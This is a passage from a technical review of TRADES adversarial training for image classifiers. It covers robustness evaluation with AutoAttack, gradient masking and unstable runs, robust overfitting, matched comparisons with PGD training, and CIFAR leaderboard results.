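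Bunzel's baseline, an ordinary ResNet-18, classifies 93.02% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. In the 2019 sweep, TRADES is 1.7 points less accurate than this baseline at beta 0.1, 6.0 points less at beta 1 and 11.3 points less at beta 5. If every attack on the ordinary network succeeds, even beta 0.1 lowers the expected error only when attackers perturb more than about 6% of the inputs. Below that rate, TRADES is worth using only if a successful attack does more damage than an ordinary mistake.

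## Testing a trained model and detecting false robustness

Choosing beta requires an estimate of boundary error, and a weak attack makes that estimate too low. An evaluator should attack the network in several ways and count an image as robust only if every attack fails. These tests can also reveal gradient masking, which affects some TRADES runs, mainly at low beta on datasets with many classes.

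### Attacks on the 2019 networks

Zhang and colleagues ran six white-box attacks on their two CIFAR-10 networks, at an l-infinity budget of 0.031.

| Attack | Robust accuracy, beta 1 | Robust accuracy, beta 6 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.14% | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 48.90% | 56.43% |
| MI-FGSM (PGD with momentum) | 51.26% | 57.95% |
| DeepFool | 59.10% | 61.38% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 84.03% | 81.24% |
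| L-BFGS | 84.41% | 81.58% |

A failed attack does not prove robustness, so only the lowest figure in each column is informative. For the beta 6 network, that figure is 56.43%. Averaging the six results would give 65.9%, which is at least nine points too high.

Increasing PGD from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points because PGD had reached the limit of what it could do with that loss and fixed step size. The small drop did not mean that PGD had found nearly all the adversarial examples.

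### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack. They tested the released beta 6 network at its original budget of 0.031:

| Part | How it searches | Effort per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with automatic step sizes, raising cross-entropy | 100 steps | 55.28% |
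| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same, but pushing towards each of nine wrong classes with a different loss | 100 steps per class | 53.10% |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 100 steps per class | 53.45% |
| Square Attack | Random square-shaped changes, using only the network's scores | 5,000 queries | 59.43% |
| AutoAttack | Succeeds if any part does | | 53.08% |

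AutoAttack puts the network's robust accuracy 3.35 points below the published 56.43%. Its boundary error rises from 28.49% to 31.84%.

About a third of the drop comes from better step sizes. APGD starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far. With cross-entropy, 100 such steps produced a stronger attack than 1,000 ordinary ones.

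Most of the rest comes from changing the loss. The gradient of cross-entropy vanishes when a network is extremely confident, even if a small perturbation would change its answer. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. For scores of (5, 3, 1), with the true class first, the DLR is −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 changes neither the prediction nor the DLR. But it reduces the probabilities of the wrong classes to below $10^{-86}$, which ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, and the cross-entropy gradient disappears. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests had 79.67% accuracy under APGD-CE and 40.22% under AutoAttack.

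The Carlini–Wagner loss, which is the numerator of the DLR including its minus sign, is also a good objective. When Croce and Hein used it in PGD, robust accuracy averaged 50.42% across their networks, compared with 54.84% for cross-entropy. The 81.24% in the 2019 results is therefore probably due to how the attack was implemented or tuned. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against relying on off-the-shelf attack code without validating it.

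A three-point drop in robust accuracy under AutoAttack is normal. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues dropped from 47.04% to 44.04%. Of the 49 deterministic networks that Croce and Hein tested, 13 dropped by more than 10 points.

AutoAttack's main drawback is its running time. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* that it often takes longer than training the model. They propose a single attack that raises the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the true class, and report that it beats other single attacks on leading robust models. It could be useful for comparing checkpoints during training. Testing fewer images also saves time. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images. For an accuracy near 50%,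 that gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the full CIFAR-10 test set.

### What AutoAttack can miss

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, but stronger evaluations exist. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automatically built an ensemble of attacks and found lower robust accuracy than the best known evaluation for 29 of 45 leading defences.

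Adding further attacks to AutoAttack usually lowers the measured robust accuracy of conventional adversarially trained networks only slightly. Where the RobustBench leaderboard lists a result with a multi-target attack added, it is only 0.01 to 0.13 points below the result for AutoAttack alone. The drop is larger for defences with unusual components. One network with a differential-equation block scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% once evaluators added perturbations made on the network it was built from.

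*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) excludes three kinds of model that standard attacks handle badly: models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random outputs and models that run an optimisation for each prediction. An ordinary TRADES network does not fall into any of these categories.

AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The warning was added after AutoAttack overestimated one network's robustness. The network had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, and Square Attack had lowered it by more than 10 points. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one brought the accuracy down to 7.40%.

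RobustBench lists the released TRADES network at 53.08% robust accuracy and notes that the perturbation budget was 0.031 instead of 8/255. It marks the reliability of the result as "Unknown", but this can be determined from the published figures. Targeted APGD-DLR alone reduced robust accuracy to 53.10%, so Square Attack can have lowered it by at most another 0.02 points, a tenth of the warning threshold.

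### Checks for gradient masking

If a black-box attack works better than a white-box one, the gradients are probably misleading. The 2019 beta 1 network passes this check. Its accuracy was 87.60% under perturbations transferred from an ordinarily trained network, 70.14% under those from a PGD-trained network, and 48.90% under direct PGD. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports the same pattern for its own TRADES network on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applies the check by comparing PGD with an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and finds gradient masking in one type of model.

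Another check is to raise the perturbation budget until the attacker can replace the whole image. Accuracy should then fall to zero. In *Adversarial Concurrent Training* (2020), the accuracy of a TRADES ResNet-18 under 100-step PGD fell from 80.23% at a budget of 1/255 to 42.51% at 10/255 and 0% at 100/255. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that a ResNet-20 kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with a budget of 255/255, a clear sign that the attack was failing.

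Neither check is conclusive. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest or joint strongest single attack on all nine networks that Croce and Hein tested. Yet one of those networks was robust, with a formal proof guaranteeing at least 93.32% robust accuracy and AutoAttack measuring 93.96%. A strong black-box result is a reason to try stronger attacks, and the original figure was false if those attacks lower the accuracy.

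### Unstable TRADES runs

In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues found that two TRADES runs that differ only in their random seed can differ greatly in real robustness. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with beta 3, a batch size of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1. The perturbation budget was 8/255. For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under 10-step PGD.

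| Test | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| APGD-CE | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| APGD-DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

Someone who used only PGD would choose the unstable network, which seems better on both natural and robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, it is only about half as robust as the regular network. Its boundary error is 45.5%, compared with 33.4% for the regular network. The checkpoint selection method makes the problem worse because it favours epochs in which masking inflates PGD accuracy.

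Square Attack slightly outperformed 10-step PGD even in the regular run, so a small difference between the two means little. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if PGD accuracy exceeded Square Attack accuracy by at least 8 points. The table shows how many of ten CIFAR-100 runs with a constant learning rate were unstable at each setting.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Beta 1 | Beta 3 | Beta 6 |
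|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 512 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A low beta is the main risk. At beta 3, a larger batch or a lower learning rate prevented the failures, but neither helped at beta 1.

How often runs fail also depends on the dataset. With a batch size of 256, one of six CIFAR-10 runs failed at beta 1 and none failed at beta 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, two of three runs failed at beta 1, all three at beta 3, and none at beta 6.

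Cutting the learning rate during training, as most recipes do, stabilised TRADES on CIFAR-100 at beta 3 but not at beta 1. All three runs at beta 1 failed, averaging 28.80% accuracy under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack. The three runs at beta 3 averaged almost the same accuracy under PGD, 28.49%, but 22.86% under AutoAttack.

### Why the gradients become misleading

Li and colleagues attribute the false robustness to the interaction between the training attack and the KL term. A network can keep that term low by keeping its predictions stable for all perturbations within the budget. It can also do so by making the loss surface so uneven that the attack's ten gradient steps usually end at a harmless point, even though damaging perturbations remain. Adversarial logit pairing had the same weakness, which later attacks exposed.

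Several measurements from an unstable run fit this account. Training accuracy on attacked images rose suddenly and in some epochs exceeded accuracy on clean images, so the attack was helping the network classify them correctly. At epoch 102, when the instability began, the gradient of the KL term spiked in several batches while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed steady.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues kept the TRADES loss for the weight update but found the perturbations with ordinary PGD, which uses the true label. The overestimation of robustness almost disappeared, though natural accuracy was 3.2 points lower than in regular TRADES runs. This supports their view that the label-free attack causes the overestimation, but it does not explain why a smaller beta makes masking more likely.

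They also measured how well the attack converges, using the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If $g$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy at the attacked image $x^k$, then

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\delta \in S}\,\langle x+\delta-x^k,\, g\rangle = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x,\, g\rangle.$$

The FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if it were linear around $x^k$. For a single colour value with a gradient of 10 and a budget of 0.03, the FOSC is 0.2 if the attack has raised the value by only 0.01, and zero if it has raised it by the full 0.03. A high FOSC after the last step means that the attack has stopped at a poor point, often because the gradient keeps changing direction. In the unstable run, the FOSC jumped while PGD accuracy barely changed.

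A low FOSC does not prove that gradients are reliable, because FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero. It therefore misses gradient masking caused by extreme confidence. FOSC grows with the perturbation budget and the size of the gradient, so a threshold chosen for one network may not suit another.

Gradient alignment between attack steps, which Li and colleagues also tracked, has similar limits. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) found that small, adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST networks with similar alignment and loss curves had very different robust accuracy. These signals help locate a problem during training, but they can't replace a robustness test.

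### Self-healing and the noise repair

Some unstable runs recover without intervention, which Li and colleagues call self-healing. In one run, training accuracy on clean images dipped and the FOSC fell almost to zero, both at epoch 142. They suggest that a difficult batch caused a large weight update, which moved the network out of the uneven region. A run can therefore end in a healthy state even though its saved "best" checkpoint comes from the masked period.

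Their repair deliberately causes such a disturbance. After each epoch, the trainer computes the FOSC on validation images. If it exceeds a threshold, the trainer does not save the checkpoint, and it adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, about 5% of the epoch at a batch size of 256. This adds little computation because validation already runs the PGD attack used to compute the FOSC.

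The table compares the repair with replacing the training attack, on CIFAR-100 with beta set to 3. The repaired runs use the same seeds as the unstable ones.

| Runs | Natural accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.42% | 24.40% | 20.09% |
| Unstable | 54.24% | 27.63% | 12.92% |
| Unstable seeds with the noise repair | 52.90% | 24.50% | 19.99% |
| PGD as the training attack | 50.26% | 24.22% | 19.98% |

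The repair restores normal robustness, and natural accuracy is only about half a point lower than in regular runs. Adversarial weight perturbation, a common addition to TRADES meant to flatten the loss surface, did not help. With it, all ten runs at beta 1 and all ten at beta 3 failed.

### How far to trust plain TRADES

Li and colleagues conclude that plain TRADES should not be fully trusted as a baseline for problems with more than two classes unless the trainer applies their remedies, but this is too broad for the usual CIFAR-10 setting. None of their six runs at beta 6 failed there, although that result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 39%. Stronger evidence comes from Pang and colleagues, who trained a WRN-34-10 with TRADES and the higher weight decay from five random seeds and found an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.94 ± 0.10% at 8/255. A single masked run would have made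 that spread much wider.

The warning is justified at low beta and on datasets with many classes. Even at beta 6, one of ten CIFAR-100 runs failed. Those runs used the batch size of 128 and learning rate of 0.1 that Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, but kept the learning rate constant. The 2019 sweep of beta tested its networks only with PGD, so its robust accuracies at beta 1 and below may be too high.

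The failure counts appear to rest on this one group's experiments. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites them without repeating the training runs, and includes the FOSC in a screening step before computationally intensive attacks. Talluri reports that masking was present in 92% of the configurations the screen flagged. That figure does not measure how many masked networks the screen missed.

### Testing checklist

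1. **State the threat model.** Give the norm and the exact budget, including whether it is 0.031 or 8/255. Put the network in evaluation mode and check that the attack works on the same pixel scale as the budget.
2. **Watch for masking during training.** Log accuracy on clean and attacked training images, and the FOSC on validation images. Investigate any epoch in which attacked images become easier than clean ones or the FOSC jumps.
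3. **Choose the checkpoint on validation images.** Don't rely on PGD accuracy alone. Compare the leading checkpoints with Square Attack or a small AutoAttack run as well.
4. **Measure natural error on the full test set.** Then run PGD with 20 steps, and again with more steps and several random starts. If accuracy keeps falling, the attack has not converged.
5. **Run the standard version of AutoAttack.** Use the full test set if possible, and give the number of images if not.
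6. **Combine all the attacks image by image.** Count an image as robust only if it survives every one.
7. **Compare Square Attack with the gradient attacks.** If it lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond them, rerun it with many restarts.
8. **Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero.** If it levels off above zero, the attack is failing.
9. **Design an attack for any unusual component.** AutoAttack alone is not enough for a network with random outputs, blocked gradients or an optimisation inside each prediction.
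10. **Repeat training with several seeds.** Test every run with AutoAttack, particularly if beta is below 6 or the dataset has many classes.
11. **Repair or retrain a masked network.** Raise beta, enlarge the batch, lower the learning rate or use the noise repair, then repeat the tests.

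## Comparing TRADES with plain adversarial training on CIFAR

In the 2019 results, TRADES had 56.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for PGD adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the same two networks still differ by nine points. When both methods were given the same training recipe, the difference was mostly one to two points on wide networks and less than half a point on a ResNet-18. The rest of the 2019 gap came from the recipe, mainly the epoch at which training stopped.

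### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers seldom get worse on test images when they train for longer, but adversarially trained ones do. Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment at 8/255. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training loss kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020), a PreAct ResNet-18 withstood the attack on 84% of its training images after 200 epochs, but on only 43% of the test images.

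Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on every dataset they tried. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, robust error rose from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet. They also tried stronger weight penalties, masking out patches of the training images and blending pairs of images, but none of these improved much on keeping an earlier checkpoint. Only combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images gave a larger improvement, lowering robust error on CIFAR-10 to 40.2%.

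This matters for the 2019 comparison because only TRADES used early stopping. Its code ends training one epoch after the learning-rate cut, while Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and kept the final network. With early stopping, PGD training reached 43.2% robust error, compared with the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES without early stopping, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6%, within a point of fully trained PGD.

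They chose these checkpoints on the test images, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. On a PreAct ResNet-18, choosing the checkpoint on 1,000 held-out training images instead gave 46.9% robust error, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint on the test set.

Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone matches the gains of virtually all the newer methods, including TRADES. That conclusion is too strong for TRADES, because the two runs differed in weight decay as well as in the loss. Their PGD training used a weight decay of 0.0005, while the TRADES code uses 0.0002.

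### Both losses in one setup

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) found that TRADES was more robust than plain adversarial training when both used the same network (WRN-28-10), weight decay (0.0005) and stopping rule. For each method, they kept the checkpoint that did best under 40-step PGD on 1,024 held-out images and tested it with the main AutoAttack components plus a further targeted attack.

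They also swapped the training attacks, so PGD training used the label-free KL attack and TRADES used the cross-entropy attack. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Loss in the weight update | Attack during training | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Cross-entropy (standard) | 84.85% / 50.80% | 90.93% / 58.41% |
| PGD training | KL | 88.21% / 48.53% | 91.86% / 56.89% |
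| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% / 52.76% | 89.12% / 58.98% |
| TRADES | KL (standard) | 82.74% / 51.91% | 88.36% / 59.45% |

Standard TRADES has higher robust accuracy than standard PGD training, by 1.11 points without extra data and 1.04 points with it. Both differences are more than four times the spread of PGD training over ten runs, which was ±0.23 and ±0.25 points. The TRADES figures come from the run that did better on the validation images out of two, but this selection adds only about 0.1 points on average if TRADES varies as much as PGD training.

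The gain comes from the TRADES weight update, which raised robust accuracy by 0.6 to 3.4 points over the PGD training update with either attack. Switching to the KL attack lowered robust accuracy in three of the four cases. The exception was TRADES with unlabelled images, perhaps because another classifier labels those images and the KL attack, which ignores labels, is unaffected by that classifier's mistakes.

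However, PGD training can match the robustness of TRADES in other ways. When Gowal and colleagues raised the perturbation size used in training from 8/255 to 9.6/255 and still tested at 8/255, PGD training reached 83.60% natural and 51.81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra data. The resulting model was almost exactly as robust as the TRADES model and nearly a point more accurate on clean images. With added unlabelled images, the larger perturbations helped less, and TRADES stayed 0.7 points ahead on robust accuracy. Without extra data, averaging the weights over the course of training added 1.41 points to PGD training, more than switching to TRADES did.

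### Weight decay and other settings

The experiments by Pang and colleagues explain why the two groups disagreed. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. "Mode" is the batch normalisation mode used during the training attack.

| Weight decay | PGD training, training mode | TRADES, training mode | TRADES, evaluation mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% | 51.54% |
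| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% | 53.80% |

Rice and colleagues effectively compared the PGD cell in the bottom row with the last TRADES cell in the top row, since those cells match the settings in the two codebases. PGD training is better by 0.65 points in that comparison, but TRADES is better by 1.6 to 2.8 points within either row.

Low weight decay reduces robustness partly because robust overfitting sets in earlier. Overfitting can't explain the whole effect, though, because Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate at epoch 40, before the networks with low weight decay began to overfit, and those networks were still less robust. Natural accuracy hardly changed, so someone who tunes weight decay on clean images would miss the problem.

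Several other settings matter as much as the choice of loss:

- **Optimiser.** Replacing stochastic gradient descent with Adam lowered the AutoAttack accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 from 48.51% to 44.04%.
- **Batch size.** On a WRN-34-10, raising the batch from 128 to 512 at the same learning rate lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%. Raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back to 55.49%.
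- **Activation function.** Replacing ReLU with Softplus, a smooth version of it, added 1.4 points to TRADES on a ResNet-18 and almost nothing on a WRN-34-10.
- **Label smoothing.** A moderate amount added 0.8 points to PGD training on a WRN-34-10.

Warming up the learning rate at the start of training made little difference.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

Early stopping avoids robust overfitting by giving up the rest of the training run. Wu and colleagues propose adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) to make the rest useful. Before each update, the trainer shifts the weights a small distance in the direction that most raises the loss on the attacked images. In each layer, the shift is at most a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights, 0.5% in their main CIFAR-10 runs. The trainer computes the gradient at the shifted weights, applies the update and then removes the shift.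 This favours weights around which the loss is flat, and adds about 8% to training time.

On CIFAR-100, the robust accuracy of a PGD-trained PreAct ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD fell from 27.22% at its best checkpoint to 20.82% at its final one. With adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the drop was from 30.71% to 30.28%.

AWP also changes the comparison between the two losses. Without AWP, PGD training and TRADES had nearly equal robust accuracy under 20-step PGD (56.10% and 56.33%) on a WRN-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10. With AWP, TRADES led by 1.1 points under the same attack and by 2.1 points under AutoAttack (56.17% against 54.04%). The spread over five runs was below 0.40 points. Wu and colleagues used the test images to pick the best checkpoint for each attack, so all these figures are slightly too high, but they did this for both methods.

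Comparing AWP networks at low beta still requires AutoAttack, because PGD can overestimate robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, the ten CIFAR-100 runs at beta 3 that showed gradient masking averaged 31.80% accuracy under 10-step PGD but only 16.23% under AutoAttack.

### The matched results together

The table collects comparisons in which one group trained models with both methods. All use an l-infinity budget of 8/255 in training and testing. The accuracy columns give natural accuracy, then robust accuracy, and the last column gives the robust accuracy of TRADES minus that of PGD training.

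| Source | Data | Network | Test attack | PGD training | TRADES | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 83.48% / 48.75% | 81.45% / 49.06% | +0.31 |
| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | 87.38% / 51.93% | 85.48% / 53.80% | +1.87 |
| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-20 | AutoAttack | 87.62% / 53.14% | 86.43% / 54.39% | +1.25 |
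| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | AutoAttack parts and a targeted attack | 84.85% / 50.80% | 82.74% / 51.91% | +1.11 |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and unlabelled images | WRN-28-10 | AutoAttack parts and a targeted attack | 90.93% / 58.41% | 88.36% / 59.45% | +1.04 |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 20-step PGD | 86.07% / 56.10% | 84.65% / 56.33% | +0.23 |
| Wu and colleagues, with AWP | CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | 85.57% / 54.04% | 85.36% / 56.17% | +2.13 |
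| Kozyra and Reinert, no augmentation | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 66.03% / 17.80% | 67.07% / 18.90% | +1.10 |
| Waseda and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 83.77% / 42.42% | 81.25% / 48.54% | +6.12 |
| Waseda and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | 86.06% / 46.26% | 84.33% / 51.75% | +5.49 |
| Waseda and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 55.82% / 19.50% | 54.74% / 23.60% | +4.10 |
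| Waseda and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | 59.83% / 23.94% | 57.61% / 26.88% | +2.94 |

Most of these rows come from single runs, so the spread between seeds has to be estimated from other sources. For a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, *ExGrad* (2026) reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 51.84 ± 0.33% for PGD training, and Pang and colleagues report 53.94 ± 0.10% for TRADES over five seeds. With these spreads, the difference between one run of each method varies by about 0.34 points, so a gap below roughly 0.7 points could be chance.

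By that standard, TRADES is more robust than PGD training on wide networks. Pang and colleagues' results on both wide networks meet the standard, as do both of Gowal and colleagues' results and the AWP comparison. The 0.31-point difference on the ResNet-18 is too small. Kozyra and Reinert's 1.10-point difference looks large enough, but it also falls short because their setup was much noisier. They trained TRADES without augmentation in two separate experiments, and AutoAttack accuracy was 18.9% in one and 22.0% in the other.

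Waseda and colleagues report differences between TRADES and PGD training that are far larger than any variation between seeds, but these probably come from a weak PGD baseline. Their TRADES networks score about as well as other groups', but their PGD networks on CIFAR-10 score about six points lower than those of Pang and colleagues with the same architectures. They train for 25 epochs after the first learning-rate cut, which is long enough for robust overfitting to set in.

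This leaves little good evidence for CIFAR-100. The PGD baseline looks weak there too, since it scored 23.94% on a WRN-34-10, while *ExGrad* reports 24.42 ± 0.29% for PGD training on a much smaller WRN-28-4. PGD training lost 6.4 points to overfitting in Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs, which would be enough to explain TRADES's whole lead.

The extra robustness also comes with lower natural accuracy. If all errors are equally harmful, TRADES is the better choice for the wide networks that Pang and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues trained without AWP only when attackers perturb more than about 49% to 71% of inputs. With AWP, TRADES lowered natural accuracy by just 0.21 points, and the threshold is about 9%. This is the best case for choosing TRADES, but it rests on a single comparison by the group that proposed AWP.

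### Setting up a fair comparison

Copying baselines from other papers can easily lead to a wrong conclusion. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists a TRADES ResNet-18 with 46.98% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Pang and colleagues obtained 49.06%. That two-point difference is larger than the effect of the loss in most of the matched comparisons. Copying is reasonable only when the protocol is identical, as in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), which takes its baselines from an existing benchmark and uses exactly the same network, schedule, checkpoint rule and attacks.

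Otherwise the experimenter should train both methods with the same architecture, augmentation, optimiser, batch size, schedule, weight decay and batch-normalisation mode. Any extra, such as AWP or weight averaging, should go to both. Both should also use the same rule for choosing the checkpoint and the same final AutoAttack test. With five seeds per method and the spreads above, a difference of about 0.3 points is detectable. The experimenter should report the average of all the runs, since reporting only the best one favours whichever method had more attempts.

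A single setting of each method shows only one point on its tradeoff between natural and robust accuracy. *ExGrad* runs TRADES at beta 3, 6 and 9 on one schedule, and Gowal and colleagues varied the perturbation budget used in PGD training. Varying both settings gives a tradeoff curve for each method, and TRADES has the better loss only if it reaches higher robust accuracy at the same natural accuracy. The results at 9.6/255 suggest that the two curves may be very close on CIFAR-10 without extra data.

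## TRADES on the CIFAR and ImageNet leaderboards

TRADES beats PGD training by only a point or two in matched comparisons, yet most of the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 networks use it. The leading network has 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network, and was trained with almost the same loss function. More training images, better image generators and larger networks explain nearly all of the rise. TRADES also works on ImageNet, but no single training recipe dominates there.

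### The NeurIPS 2018 challenge

TRADES first became well known through the Adversarial Vision Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018. Attackers competed against defenders on Tiny ImageNet. The defending models returned only a predicted label, so attackers saw neither gradients nor probabilities. The organisers scored each defence by the smallest l2 perturbation the leading attacks needed to fool it. Zhang and colleagues entered residual networks trained with TRADES and came first out of about 2,000 submissions. The mean perturbation needed to fool their model was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up.

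This is weak evidence for the loss itself, because the entries differed in architecture and training recipe. Attacks that use only labels are also weaker than white-box attacks. Croce and colleagues note that a contest with a deadline can identify only the best defences available at the time.

The released TRADES network and the one from Mądry and colleagues then became the usual targets for new attacks. Croce and colleagues feared that some attacks had become overfitted to these two networks. On the Mądry network, the best and second-best known attacks differed by 0.03 points. RobustBench gave attack designers more than 80 networks to test their attacks on.

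### How RobustBench admits and ranks models

Developers who want to enter a model need a public paper describing the method, and they must share the trained weights with the maintainers, who then run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may list a model as "unverified" based on its developers' own AutoAttack result, but they reserve the right to delete it if they never receive the weights. The restrictions on zero gradients, randomness and optimisation loops also apply.

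Each leaderboard fixes a norm and a perturbation budget. For l-infinity attacks, the budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Models are ranked by the lowest robust accuracy that AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation has produced. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, so a model can drop in rank years after its release.

The RobustBench leaderboard also marks models that used extra data, meaning real images from outside the dataset. Images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 do not count, so a network trained on 300 million of them can appear under "no extra data".

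RobustBench does not record each entry's training loss, so finding out whether TRADES is the default requires checking the accompanying papers.

### Unlabelled photographs

Researchers can compute the KL term of TRADES on any image because, unlike the cross-entropy term and PGD training, it doesn't need a label.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, took advantage of this with 500,000 unlabelled photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10. They used the TRADES loss in robust self-training, where an ordinary classifier labels the extra images, a method Raghunathan and colleagues later analysed. The KL term does not use these labels, so a wrong label misdirects only the cross-entropy term.

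The resulting WRN-28-10 has 59.53% robust accuracy on RobustBench, 6.45 points more than the original TRADES network, which is larger. But PGD training can also use images labeled by another classifier. In a matched experiment by Gowal and colleagues with 500,000 such images, TRADES beat PGD training by 1.04 points. It is therefore convenient that the KL term doesn't need labels, but most of the gain comes from the images.

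### Generated photographs

Suitable real images are hard to find for many datasets, so in 2021 researchers began to generate images instead. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Once trained, it can turn pure noise into a new image by removing the noise step by step. A diffusion model trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images can generate millions more.

The generator's images probably help because a steady supply of new images limits robust overfitting, even though the generator was trained on no more real images than the classifier.

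*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) used a million generated images and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. It also averaged the model's weights over the course of training. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) increased the number of generated images to 100 million. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a better generator and raised the record to 70.69% with only 50 million images.

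Their recipe became standard. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) adopted it almost unchanged in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It uses the TRADES loss with beta 5, ten attack steps of 2/255, a weight decay of 0.0005, label smoothing and weight averaging. In their best run, one training image in eight came from CIFAR-10 and the rest came from generators.

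The table lists CIFAR-10 results from this line of work, using RobustBench's best known robust accuracies. A WRN-28-10 has about 36 million weights, a WRN-70-16 has 267 million and a WRN-94-16 has roughly 365 million.

| Work | Loss | Added images | Network | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | TRADES, beta 6 | None | WRN-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
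| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | TRADES | 500,000 real | WRN-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
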